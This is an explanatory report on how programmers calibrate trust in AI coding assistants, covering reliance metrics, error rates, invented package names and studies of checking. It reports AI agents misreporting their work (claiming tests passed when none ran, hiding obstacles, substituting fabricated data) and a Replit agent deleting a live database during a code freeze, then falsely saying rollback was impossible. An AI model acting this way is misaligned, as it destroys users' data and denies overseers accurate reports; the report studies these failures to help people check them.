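# Calibrating Trust in AI Pair Programming After Confident False Claims

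## Trust, reliance and false claims in AI-assisted programming

AI pair programming is writing software with a coding assistant, an AI system that completes code, answers questions in chat or carries out programming tasks. Assistants word true and false statements in much the same way, so programmers have to decide many times a day which statements to act on and which to check first. Researchers studied this kind of decision among pilots, ships' crews and factory operators long before language models existed, and research on programming has borrowed much of its vocabulary from those studies.

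Suppose a programmer asks for a function that downloads invoices from a payment service and retries when the network fails. The assistant returns code with the message, "Done. The function now retries failed requests up to three times, and all tests pass." The code contains a setting for the number of retries, but no other line uses it, and the first timeout stops the program. No tests were run. Both parts of the message are confident false claims, meaning false statements that carry no sign of doubt. The part about the tests is also a fabricated claim, which is a confident false claim with no basis. A reference to a software package that does not exist would be another example. The programmer can find the missing retries by reading the code, but needs a test log or a fresh run to find out whether the tests pass.

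### Pair programming and its AI forms

Pair programming began as a practice between two people, which Ma, Wu and Koedinger (2023), in *Is AI the better programming partner?*, trace to the Agile software movement of the 1990s. Two programmers share one computer, keyboard and mouse. The "driver" types the code, while the "navigator" plans, reviews, helps to debug and suggests alternatives. They swap roles at intervals so that both stay engaged. Pairs spend about a third of their time mainly talking, so each partner has to explain what they are doing. A good pair builds up what Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, call "togetherness" this way, meaning that each knows how well the other understands the product, the goal and the process. For example, a driver who is unsure how the retry logic works will often show it by pausing or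 asking.

GitHub advertised its Copilot assistant as "your AI pair programmer" before anyone had thoroughly tested the comparison with human pairs. Ma and colleagues compared the research on human pairs with the research on Copilot and found mixed results for both, but no study that tested human pairs, human-AI pairs and lone programmers against one another. The comparison also covers three rather different ways of working.

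Inline completion, in which the assistant proposes the next stretch of code while the programmer types, is the oldest form of AI assistance. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first release of Copilot in 2021 offered nothing else. False claims in this form are implied by the code rather than stated, for instance when a call passes an option the library does not have.

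In chat, the programmer describes a problem in ordinary language and gets back code with an explanation. *Prompts Blend Requirements and Solutions*, a 2026 paper, describes code completion as preserving the old habit of building a program piece by piece, while chat moves the problem-solving into the conversation. The chat assistant also makes explicit claims about what the code does or why a bug occurs, and programmers rely on them. Tang and colleagues analysed 11,579 chat sessions that developers had left in public code repositories. The developers tended to paste in error messages instead of diagnosing the bug, to ask how the system behaved instead of reading the code, and to ask the assistant to validate its own work. Two thirds of the repositories had a single contributor, so the finding describes personal projects better than company teams.

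A coding agent is a coding assistant that edits files, runs commands and reports on its own work. GitHub says its agentic features can work without direct human supervision, though they typically need a person's approval for sensitive steps such as running terminal commands or merging a pull request (a proposed code change that is reviewed before it joins the main code). *Agentic Education* (2026) describes the agent as the driver and the programmer as a reviewer. Agents make a kind of claim that completion tools do not, because they report on events the programmer did not watch. The boundaries between the three forms of assistant are also fading, since Copilot and its rival Cursor now offer all of them and a programmer may switch between them within a single task.

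Ververs and colleagues ran a survey in August and September 2026 that included 171 respondents who used agents. Of these, 66% would leave implementing a change and checking it with tests mainly or wholly to the agent, while 86% kept the final judgment that a change is ready to ship mainly or wholly human. The percentages are rough because the researchers recruited through personal contacts and LinkedIn. This division of work is awkward because the human signs off on the change, but a large part of the evidence for signing off is a test result that the agent produced and summarised.

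### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that is the usual starting point for work on the subject, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is a person's attitude or expectation about how far they can depend on a partner. It matters only where the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person does with the partner's output, such as accepting, checking or rejecting it.

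Lee and See treated trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and linked them with a model taken from social psychology. Beliefs about a system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. A programmer may doubt an assistant's claim about retries and merge the code anyway because the release is due in ten minutes. Another may fully believe the claim and still run the tests because the team's rules require it. Workload, self-confidence and the effort of using or checking a tool all affect whether trust leads to reliance, which is why Lee and See wrote that trust guides reliance without completely determining it.

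Studies of programmers have often ignored the difference between trust and reliance. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field and found articles, some with co-authors at companies that sell assistants, that equated trust with a high rate of accepted suggestions. The researchers pointed out that many developers use AI assistants despite distrusting their accuracy.

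*Relationships Between Trust, Compliance, and Performance for Novice Programmers* (Gardella, Bolton and Riggs, 2026) suggests that trust and reliance can be only loosely connected. In the experiment, 27 students in introductory courses solved short Python tasks with Copilot in 20-minute blocks and reported their trust before and after each block. Trust beforehand did not predict how much of Copilot's output they used. Using more of it was associated with higher scores, and higher scores with more trust afterwards. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and Copilot handled the tasks well, so accepting its suggestions was nearly always right. The study is therefore thin evidence that trust has no influence on acceptance, but it is a decent reason not to treat a count of accepted suggestions as a measure of trust.

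For Lee and See, the goal is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the partner's actual reliability on the kind of task at hand, so more trust is not better in itself. They use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Someone who trusts an assistant that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. They use "specificity" for whether trust attaches to particular functions or to the system as a whole. An assistant could be reliable at renaming variables across a project but not at describing which tests it ran, so a single level of trust would be wrong for at least one of those jobs.

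### Calibration in the model and in the person

"Calibration" has a different meaning when applied to a model, where it is how closely the model's stated or computed confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence to a set of answers, four in five of them are correct. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models for their confidence on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and were underconfident on some easy sets. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and none of the question sets involved programming, so the figures do not carry over to current coding agents. If the pattern does hold for those agents, it would be unhelpful to programmers, who most need a warning on hard problems.

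A person is well calibrated when their confidence in the assistant matches its accuracy, and they can be poorly calibrated even when the model is well calibrated. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of calibration in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They computed the model's internal confidence in each answer, then showed people the question with the model's explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, readers' calibration came closer to the model's. Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested, and the participants were members of the public answering trivia and exam questions. But the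 result about length concerns how people read, and there is no obvious reason it wouldn't apply to programmers.

People can misjudge their own checking as well. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) collected 527 written accounts from researchers who program, each about one task done with an AI tool. Respondents' confidence in their evaluation of the output was associated with their confidence in the tool and in themselves, but not reliably with the checks they reported. These accounts are recollections, and the terse ones may leave out checks that took place, but people's confidence in their checking seems to be a poor guide to how they checked.

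The wording of a claim is often the first thing a programmer has to go on, but fluent, firm wording is weak evidence of truth because a language model can produce it as readily for a false statement as for a true one. Evidence supports a claim only to the extent that it appears more often with true claims than with false ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 of 100 claims are true, and that the assistant firmly words 76 of the true claims and 18 of the false ones. A firmly worded claim then has a 76 in 94, or 81%, chance of being true, compared with 80% before the reader sees the wording. If a real test run comes out clean for 76 of the true claims and only 4 of the false ones, a clean run raises the chance from 80% to 76 in 80, or 95%.

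Programmers can usually judge a human colleague's claims by more than their wording. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) note in *Plausible Is Not Enough* that reviewers of a person's pull request can draw on the author's record, familiarity with that part of the system and responsiveness to questions. When an AI wrote the code, those cues become less direct, and the reviewer may not know whether the person who submitted it understands it.

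Tool-makers can add other cues to the interface. An uncertainty signal, such as a highlight on the retry loop, shows how likely an output is to be wrong. A verification signal shows or produces evidence for checking a claim. A test log attached to the message about the invoices would be one, and its absence would have been informative. A provenance label shows whether a human or an AI wrote a piece of code. This helps readers decide whom to ask about the code, but it doesn't show whether this function retries.

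### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Trust in automation can be too high or too low, and *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) introduced the standard names for the resulting behaviour. It defines "misuse" as over-reliance on automation, which leads to failures of monitoring and biased decisions, and "disuse" as neglect or underuse, for which it names false alarms as a common cause. Lee and See built their account of trust around these two terms and gave cases of each. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before running aground. In a case of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

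Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. Gardella and colleagues credit the psychologists Mosier and Skitka with the underlying observation that people overvalue a prominent automated cue even when more reliable information is available. An example is a programmer who reads "all tests pass" and merges the code without running the tests, though doing so would be easy.

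Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), in which participants who saw a statistical forecasting model make mistakes turned away from it, even though it beat the human forecasters. A developer would show the same tendency if, after finding the missing retries, they wrote every routine change by hand, including the kinds the assistant gets right more often than they do. If the assistant were worse than the alternative, dropping it would be good judgment. Accepting a suggestion after an adequate check is also good judgment.

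The same programmer can be too trusting in an unfamiliar library, accepting plausible code without checking it, and too sceptical in a familiar one, rejecting sound code. A single score for how trusting or sceptical someone is cannot represent both errors.

### Counting right and wrong reliance

A two-by-two table sorts each output by whether it was right or wrong and by whether the programmer accepted or rejected it. Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting right output. If an assistant makes 100 suggestions, 80 right and 20 wrong, and the programmer accepts 72 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones, there are 12 cases of over-reliance and 8 of under-reliance.

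| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right output | 72 (appropriate reliance) | 8 (under-reliance) | 80 |
| Wrong output | 12 (over-reliance) | 8 (appropriate rejection) | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

Each rate uses its own row total as the denominator. The programmer accepted 12 of the 20 wrong suggestions, an over-reliance rate of 60%, and rejected 8 of the 80 correct ones, an under-reliance rate of 10%. The overall acceptance rate of 84% hides the over-reliance because it looks close to ideal for an assistant that is right 80% of the time. One in seven accepted suggestions was wrong, and half of the rejected ones were correct.

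The acceptance rate hides this because it adds together two quantities that should move in opposite directions. Write *p* for the share of suggestions that are right, *u* for the under-reliance rate and *o* for the over-reliance rate. Then

acceptance rate = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)*o*.

With *p* at 0.8 and acceptance at 0.84, the equation reduces to *o* = 0.2 + 4*u*. Any pair of values that satisfies it gives the same 84%, as these three programmers do:

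| Right accepted (of 80) | Wrong accepted (of 20) | Acceptance rate | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | 84% | 20% | 0% |
| 72 | 12 | 84% | 60% | 10% |
| 64 | 20 | 84% | 100% | 20% |

The programmer in the top row catches most of the errors and rejects no good code, while the one in the bottom row accepts every error and rejects a fifth of the good code. A dashboard of acceptance rates would show them as identical. It would also mislead over time. If the assistant improved to 95 right suggestions in 100 and the programmer in the middle row kept the same two error rates, acceptance would rise from 84% to 88.5% even though the programmer's ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones had not changed.

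Total correct decisions are a better measure, but they don't distinguish between accepting a bad suggestion and rejecting a good one. The programmer in the middle row makes 80 correct decisions, 72 acceptances and 8 rejections. Someone who accepted all 100 suggestions unread would also score 80. By reviewing, the programmer kept 8 more errors out of the code but lost 8 good suggestions. Whether that was worth the time depends on how much harm an error would do. It may not be worth it for a throwaway script, but in code that handles payments, keeping out 8 errors is probably worth rewriting 8 good functions by hand.

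The table simplifies in two ways. It omits checking, although a programmer who runs the tests before accepting a suggestion relies on the assistant less than one who accepts it without testing. It also classifies reliance by outcome, whereas some researchers use "over-reliance" for the habit of accepting large amounts of code unread, whether or not the code is wrong. Gardella and colleagues point out that the term is used in both ways. Under the stricter definition, accepting unread code is over-reliance only if the code is wrong. The habit is still risky, because a programmer who never reads the code will accept wrong suggestions at the same rate as right ones.

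To fill in the table, a programmer also needs to know which suggestions were wrong, which working programmers seldom do. Uncaught errors look like successes until something breaks, so the programmer has to estimate the 20 in the bottom row.

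## Estimating how often an assistant's claims are false

Programmers rarely know how many of an assistant's claims are wrong, but they can use published error rates as a starting estimate. These rates vary with what a claim is about, as does the time an unchecked error takes to surface. People may build other work on a false claim before they discover the error.

### Five kinds of false claim

| What the claim is about | Example | When the error surfaces if nobody checks |
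|---|---|---|
| A package or interface that does not exist | "The library has a built-in retry option" | At installation or when the line first runs, though sometimes never |
| How existing code works | "Only the invoice page uses this function" | When someone changes the code on the strength of the explanation |
| The cause of a bug | "The payment service is dropping connections" | When the bug comes back after the fix |
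| A proposed design | "A larger cache will make the report load quickly" | When the design meets real data or traffic |
| Work the agent says it has done | "All tests pass" | When something depends on that work |

An invented name usually causes the quickest failure. The package manager cannot find the package, or the program stops at the line that calls the missing function. But Python looks up a function only when the line that calls it runs, so an invented call inside an error handler can go unnoticed for months until that error occurs. An invented option can go unnoticed even longer, because some libraries ignore options they do not recognise.

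False explanations have no such moment of failure, because no computer runs them. If the claim about the invoice page is wrong, it does no harm until someone changes the function and breaks another page. By then, few people will trace the fault to something an assistant wrote weeks earlier.

Wrong diagnoses can look right for a while, especially when a bug is intermittent. Suppose a crash happens at random about once a week. After a fix that does nothing, there is still a 37% chance of a week without a crash, so one crash-free week is weak evidence that the diagnosis was correct.

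A flawed design may work on test data and fail only under real traffic, when replacing it takes a lot of work. How long a false claim about finished work goes unnoticed depends on who needs the work next. In the invoice example, the missing retries would show up at the first network failure, while the false claim about the tests would go unnoticed until a colleague or an automated build next ran them.

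### Error rates in one project

The most detailed error rates for explanations, diagnoses and proposals come from a study of a single piece of software. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) analyses the record of a 21,000-line Python tool that recovers message formats from compiled Apple software. Anthropic's Claude models wrote all of its code and tests over several weeks, in response to 678 user instructions across 25 sessions.

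To get checkable claims from the conversations, Leith had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, split the 678 responses into 9,967 components of roughly one statement each. Leith kept the 6,818 that appeared in concluding paragraphs, bold takeaways or summary tables, where readers are most likely to look. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 then each classified these components by type. Questions, opinions, plans and hedged statements were not scored, so the rates cover only firm claims.

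A script gathered evidence for each claim by re-running code, searching files and tracing the project's history. A model read the evidence, looked for more if necessary and gave a verdict. It checked facts and explanations against the code as it stood when Claude made the claim, and judged diagnoses and proposals by the project's later history. A diagnosis was correct if a fix aimed at the stated cause later removed the symptom, and a proposal was correct if the change went in and worked. Both models scored a sample of about 3,900 claims, to which Leith had added extra claims of the rarer types.

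| Type of claim | Accurate, by Claude's verdicts | 95% interval | Accurate, by GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting or verifying a fact | 2,321 of 2,461 (94.3%) | 93.3–95.2% | 94.4% |
| Explaining a mechanism | 381 of 418 (91.1%) | 88.0–93.5% | 89.5% |
| Diagnosing a cause | 275 of 308 (89.3%) | 85.3–92.3% | 90.5% |
| Proposing a fix | 565 of 712 (79.4%) | 76.2–82.2% | 79.8% |

Claims of fact were the most reliable. The table doesn't show whether explanations or diagnoses were less reliable, because the intervals overlap and the two types ranked in opposite orders for the two models.

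The 79.4% accuracy rate for proposals is misleadingly low because it treats every proposal the user turned down as inaccurate, even if the reason was cost or risk. Leaving out the 107 declined proposals raises accuracy to 565 of 605, or 93.4%, which is close to the rate for facts. That figure is probably too high, since the user may have turned down some bad proposals before they could fail.

Leith describes one error of each type, discovered in different ways. Only 33 seconds after computing how many times certain functions ran, Claude wrote that they ran "millions of times", though the highest count was 296,681. Claude also got backwards which part of the program handled certain data, and the error lasted 13 minutes, until Claude looked into why four tests were still failing.

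In the faulty diagnosis, Claude said the user could not find a file because of a barrier between Claude's sandbox and the user's computer. In fact, the file had never existed, because a tool outage had made every attempt to create it fail silently. A few lines later, Claude ran the same command and got the same error, which disproved the diagnosis, but it did not acknowledge the contradiction. The faulty proposal was to raise a scanning limit from 1,000 instructions to recover missing values. The user asked for a test first, and even a limit of 30,000 recovered no more values.

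These rates come from one tool in an unusual specialty, and Claude models had written all of the code that Claude was explaining. Claude might do worse on an old codebase full of undocumented decisions, or better on an ordinary web application.

Using language models as checkers is another source of doubt, because Claude judged Claude's claims and two models can make the same mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar verdicts, which is some evidence that Claude did not favour its own claims. A human researcher also checked 400 verdicts, half of them favourable, and agreed with 98.2% of the verdicts on facts and 93.3% of those on proposals. The researcher's corrections would have changed each rate by at most 0.6 percentage points. However, the rates leave out claims that the checkers could not reproduce, and those may have been false more often.

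A programmer could instead keep a tally on their own project, but small tallies are imprecise. Someone who checks 50 claims picked at random and finds 3 false has an observed error rate of 6%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 16%. That rules out an error rate of one third, but the interval is too wide to distinguish Leith's rate for facts from the rate for diagnoses.

### How small error rates add up

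An assistant's message usually contains several claims, and a decision to merge code may need all of them to be true. If a message has *n* claims, each accurate with probability *a*, and the errors are independent, then

chance that at least one claim is false = 1 − *a*ⁿ.

At Leith's 94.3% accuracy, the chance that at least one of four factual claims is false is 1 − 0.943⁴, or about 21%. It is 44% for ten claims and 69% for twenty. Replacing two of the four factual claims with an explanation (91.1%) and a diagnosis (89.3%) raises the chance from 21% to 28%.

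Errors are independent if learning that one claim is false doesn't change how likely the others are to be false. An assistant's errors often aren't independent, because claims in the same message tend to rest on the same reading of the code. If an assistant has misunderstood which function sends the invoices, its explanation, diagnosis and proposed fix may all be wrong.

Correlation of this kind makes a message more likely to be entirely correct. In the extreme case, where four claims are either all true or all false, the chance of at least one false claim falls from 21% to 5.7%. The average number of false claims stays at 4 × 0.057, or 0.23 per message, so fewer messages contain errors, but those that do contain more of them.

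For an invented case between the extremes, suppose the assistant reads the code correctly for 90% of messages, and 98% of its claims in them are true. For the other 10% it misreads the code, and only 61% of its claims are true. Overall accuracy is still 94.3%, but the chance of at least one false claim among four is now 16%. Finding one false claim raises the chance that any other given claim in the message is false from 5.7% to 27%, because the message probably came from a misreading. If errors were independent, that chance would stay at 5.7%.

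A developer can therefore reasonably check most messages from an assistant lightly, but check a message from the same assistant thoroughly after finding one error in it. Average rates don't show which claim in a particular message is false. Finding that claim requires a direct check or a confidence score that works on code.

Leith also counted errors by response. Excluding proposals, 23.0% of responses contained at least one inaccurate claim by Claude's verdicts and 21.6% by GPT-5.6 Sol's. About 8% contained two or more, roughly a third of the faulty responses. Some of that clustering may come from length, since longer responses have more chances to contain an error. The count covers only the prominent parts of each response, so the share with an error anywhere in the text is probably higher.

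### Invented package names

The best-measured type of fabricated claim is the package hallucination, a reference to a software package that does not exist. Spracklen and colleagues produced the baseline estimate by generating 576,000 code samples with 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. They found that 5.2% of the package references from commercial models were invented, compared with 21.7% for open models, whose weights anyone can download. The samples contained 205,474 invented package names.

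Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same programming questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The share of package mentions that were invented names ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. The lowest rate was about the same as that of the best model of 2024, 3.59%. DeepSeek V3.2, the open model in the group, had a rate of 4.80%, so the large gap between open and commercial models had closed among these leading models.

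Counting by answer gives lower rates, because many answers mention no package or only real ones. Between 2.15% and 3.39% of answers contained an invented package name. The range was 3.9% to 5.9% for Python questions and 0.6% to 1.1% for JavaScript questions. The models answered without looking anything up, and an agent that can search a package registry might avoid most of these errors. Newer models may also do better. But the questions had been public since January 2025 and may have been in the models' training data, which would make the measured rates too low.

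Measurement is tricky even for a question as simple as whether a package exists. Earlier versions of Churilov's study gave rates about a quarter higher than the latest version does. They relied on outdated lists of packages and counted some correct code as invented, because a Python package can be installed under one name and used in code under another. The latest version checks every name against the live registries, with two methods and on two separate days.

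Other models and other questions produce much higher rates. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers eight models from the DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen families. Average hallucination rates were 47.9% for smaller Qwen models and 27.6% for larger ones, and 38.2% and 18.4% for Gemma. The rates of leading commercial models are therefore a poor guide for a programmer who runs a small model on a laptop.

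A question that assumes a nonexistent package is real is especially risky. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models with a request from a user who was on a deadline and needed to use a particular package, which did not exist. Sixteen of the models treated the package as real. DeepSeek V3.2 supplied an install command, a usage example, configuration options and a security tip. In another case, the model with the lowest error rate in the study attributed a nonexistent package to Microsoft, which gave the user less reason to check whether it existed.

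When an assistant invents a package name, the install command normally fails, which immediately exposes the error. But if an attacker has registered the name, a tactic known as slopsquatting, the command may succeed and install the attacker's code on the programmer's machine. Churilov found that someone had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names, about 1%, within roughly six months. At least one of the new packages carried malware, though researchers or defenders may have registered some of the others to reserve the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

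These errors are also correlated across models. All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 package names, possibly because they learned from the same tutorials and forum posts. Asking a second assistant whether a package exists is therefore a weaker check than it seems. Looking the name up in the registry shows whether the package exists, but not whether it is safe.

### False and incomplete reports of finished work

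There is no comparable published rate for completion reports. Leith's category of facts includes statements such as "Full suite green: 1174 passed, 0 failed", but it also includes claims about what a file contains, so the 94.3% is not a rate for completion reports alone.

A coding agent's false report can put a user's data at risk. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the code. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and announced safeguards, including automatic separation of development and production databases.

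The false claim about the rollback came to light only because Lemkin did not accept it. Someone who believes that recovery is impossible has little reason to try, so such a claim can cause a permanent loss without anyone learning that it was false. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes posts in which Lemkin also wrote that the agent had falsely claimed that unit tests passed. He caught the problem when batch processing failed. Masad confirmed the deletion, but the account of the false reports is Lemkin's own.

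More recent evidence comes from system cards, in which developers describe a model's capabilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of misleading final messages after coding tasks. The test counts false reports of completed actions, verification, access to tools and work still running in the background. With both models at maximum reasoning, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a simpler test, the task called for a web search but the search tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to say so in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

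The ratios suggest a large improvement between the two models, but a programmer can't use them to work out how often to expect a false report. A fourfold difference could mean a drop from 40% to 10% or from 0.4% to 0.1%. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonest behaviour and left out the standard instructions that discourage such behaviour in its products, so the rates are probably lower in ordinary use.

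In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

A completion report can mislead by omission even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose an agent has to compare new invoices with a file of past ones, finds the file missing and makes up sample data instead. "I added the comparison and it runs without errors" would be accurate, but the reader would wrongly assume that the comparison had used real past invoices. A count of false statements would miss this, so completion reports may be less dependable than their sentence-by-sentence accuracy suggests.

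*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that some early testers of GPT-6.2 also complained that it ended tasks prematurely. OpenAI responded that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. The complaints are anecdotes and don't establish a rate.

A truthful report that all tests pass can still mislead if the tests are faulty. Leith examined 105 occasions on which Claude wrote code and found 15 where a test run exposed a genuine error that Claude fixed before committing the change. Eight of these errors were in newly written tests and four were in the code under test. In the other three cases, Claude had made a correct change without updating the tests that depended on it. This method finds faulty tests only when they fail, so a faulty test that passed would have counted as a clean run.

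## Spotting where checking slips with AI and human partners

Programmers show no consistent tendency to check an AI's contributions more or less carefully than a person's. Students working live with Copilot accepted a larger share of contributions without understanding them than students working with a human partner did. Experiments that changed only the label on a piece of code gave mixed results, and two recent ones, with 832 participants in total, detected no effect of an AI label. In surveys, reviewers say they trust AI-written changes less than human-written ones.

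Each kind of evidence has a weakness. Observing live work shows what people do, but AI and human partners differ in so many ways that it is hard to identify what causes a difference in behaviour. A label experiment isolates the effect of believing that an AI wrote the code, but leaves out the conversation between partners. A survey records attitudes, which Lee and See argued guide behaviour without determining it. None of this evidence isolates the effect of catching a mistake, which can change how much a programmer relies on either partner.

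### Accepting code without understanding it

In *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots*, Welter, Schneider and colleagues (2025) compared human and AI partners by randomly assigning 19 computer science students to work either in pairs or alone with Copilot. There were six human pairs and seven Copilot sessions. Everyone had 45 minutes to fill in missing functions in a password manager written in about 400 lines of Python. Most of the functions read from or wrote to a database.

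The researchers divided the recorded speech into episodes, each starting when someone needed or offered knowledge, and classified how each episode ended. In "assimilation", the person understood the contribution and might restate it in their own words. In "trust", the person accepted it without fully understanding it, perhaps saying something like "If Copilot says so, it'll be right." Other episodes ended because people gave up, got sidetracked or decided they didn't need the knowledge.

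"Trust" in this scheme is a behaviour, so it is closer to what Lee and See call reliance. The share of episodes that ended in "trust" was more than twice as high with Copilot as in human pairs. Copilot users often assumed the code would work and barely examined it, while human pairs tended to pursue a problem until they understood it.

The gap looks smaller when counted by session, because human pairs averaged 35 episodes per session and Copilot users 18. If the Copilot users' share had been exactly double, both groups would have accepted about the same number of contributions per session without understanding them. The pairs may therefore have accepted nearly as many this way, while also having many more exchanges that ended differently.

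Copilot had advantages too. Unrelated issues cut short one eighth of the human pairs' episodes, but almost none of the episodes with Copilot. Most Copilot users forgot the commit statement, which saves changes to the database, until Copilot suggested it in one function. They then realised that the other functions needed it as well.

Thirteen sessions are not many, and the statistical tests make the evidence look stronger than it is because they compared 336 episodes, and one careless student could have contributed several of the unexamined acceptances. One person classified the episodes, although four others checked a random sample. By chance, the Copilot group also had more experience with Copilot, which may have made them more willing to accept its suggestions. They rated their experience 4.43 out of 10 on average, compared with 1.33 for the pairs.

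The recordings may also exaggerate the difference, because the pairs talked to each other while the Copilot users had to think aloud. Explaining a line of code to a partner leaves evidence of understanding, but a programmer working alone may understand the same line and say only "fine". A student in a pair might also say "I get it" out of politeness, which would make the pairs look more careful than they were.

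The version of Copilot also matters, because it ran on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and the only practical way to use it was to wait for suggestions. Students in pairs asked each other many short questions and got quick answers, which Copilot users could not easily do. Some of the unexamined acceptance may therefore have come from the difficulty of asking questions rather than from greater trust in AI. Current assistants answer questions readily, but their answers may also be false.

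In Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025), Sven Apel, whose group ran the experiment, attributes the result partly to complacency, a tendency to assume that the AI's output is probably good enough. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure complacency, and Welter and colleagues mention other possible causes, including limited time, the lack of consequences for errors and the effort of checking.

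The researchers also did not report how many of the unexamined suggestions were wrong. The experiment is therefore evidence that students checked less carefully with Copilot, but not that they accepted more wrong output, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. If nearly all the suggestions were right, the students lost little by accepting them quickly, apart from a chance to learn.

Programmers can check whether they have assimilated a piece of code or are only trusting it. Before accepting a retry function, for example, they can try to explain in their own words what it does after the third failure. If they can't, they are relying on whoever wrote it, and testing that case would be more useful than another quick read.

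### Finding bugs when the origin is known

In label experiments, everyone sees the same code, which avoids the problem of comparing a conversation with a monologue. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 participants, mostly students, three small Java projects with 12 bugs in Copilot-generated code. They told half that Copilot had written the code and the other half nothing about its origin. Everyone could use Copilot for the repairs.

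The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs, or about seven per person, while the uninformed group fixed 44.6%, or about five. The informed participants also reported more effort and looked at the code for longer. They appeared to search through the code more, for instance by jumping to a function's definition, but that difference could more easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.078).

Knowing the code's origin may have helped people decide where to look for errors. In interviews, some participants said that Copilot tended to get details such as syntax right and logic wrong, so they concentrated on the logic. Copilot also made some errors that a person would be unlikely to make, such as setting a feather colour when creating a lion in a zoo management program.

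Of the 14 participants who were not told where the code came from, 11 did not realise that an AI had written it. The experiment therefore mostly compared people who knew about the AI with people who assumed a human author or hadn't thought about it. The researchers did not tell any group that a person had written the code, so the experiment can't show whether people check AI code more carefully than code they know a person wrote.

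The participants also knew they had to find and fix bugs. In ordinary work, nobody announces that the code contains bugs, and extra suspicion has a downside when the code is right. This experiment could not measure that downside because every section they had to check contained at least one bug. With 28 people and many comparisons, the evidence that bug fixing improved (p = 0.042) is also modest.

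### Complex code and wrong suggestions

A larger experiment found that the complexity of the code had a clearer effect than whether its label credited a human or an AI. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a set of changes and accept or reject a revision proposed in it. The researchers varied both the complexity and the label, and accounted for whether the revision was correct.

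Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, because the researchers knew which revisions were wrong. The label had no statistically supported effect on the decisions and did not detectably change the effect of complexity. It could still have a small effect, but the experiment gives no reason to expect checking to slip only when the suggestion comes from an AI.

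Singh and colleagues had predicted the effect of complexity, reasoning that it adds mental effort and uncertainty and so makes a ready-made answer more attractive. This could happen in at least two ways. A reviewer might examine a complicated retry loop and miss the path on which it never retries, or might give up on following the loop and accept the revision because it looks competent.

A reviewer who misses the faulty path needs a test that makes the network fail, because more careful reading may not reveal it. A reviewer who has stopped following the code could ask the author to split the change into smaller parts or simplify it. Both remedies work whether a colleague or an AI assistant wrote the code.

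Complex changes are a particular concern with AI if coding assistants share the overconfidence that Michael and colleagues found on hard questions. Firm wording would then be least informative where reviewers are most tempted to rely on it. Before reading the assistant's explanation, programmers can decide how much to check based on the complexity of the change and the harm an error would do.

### Judging the author

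Other label experiments measured what people thought of the code or its author. Huang and colleagues (2020) showed 37 students pull requests labelled as written by a man, a woman or a machine, and recorded the students' eye movements and brain activity. According to Rahman and colleagues, the students accepted machine-labelled requests less often, but the association was small. The supposed machine author was the kind of automated repair tool that existed before today's language models, so the result is weak evidence of how people regard a current coding agent.

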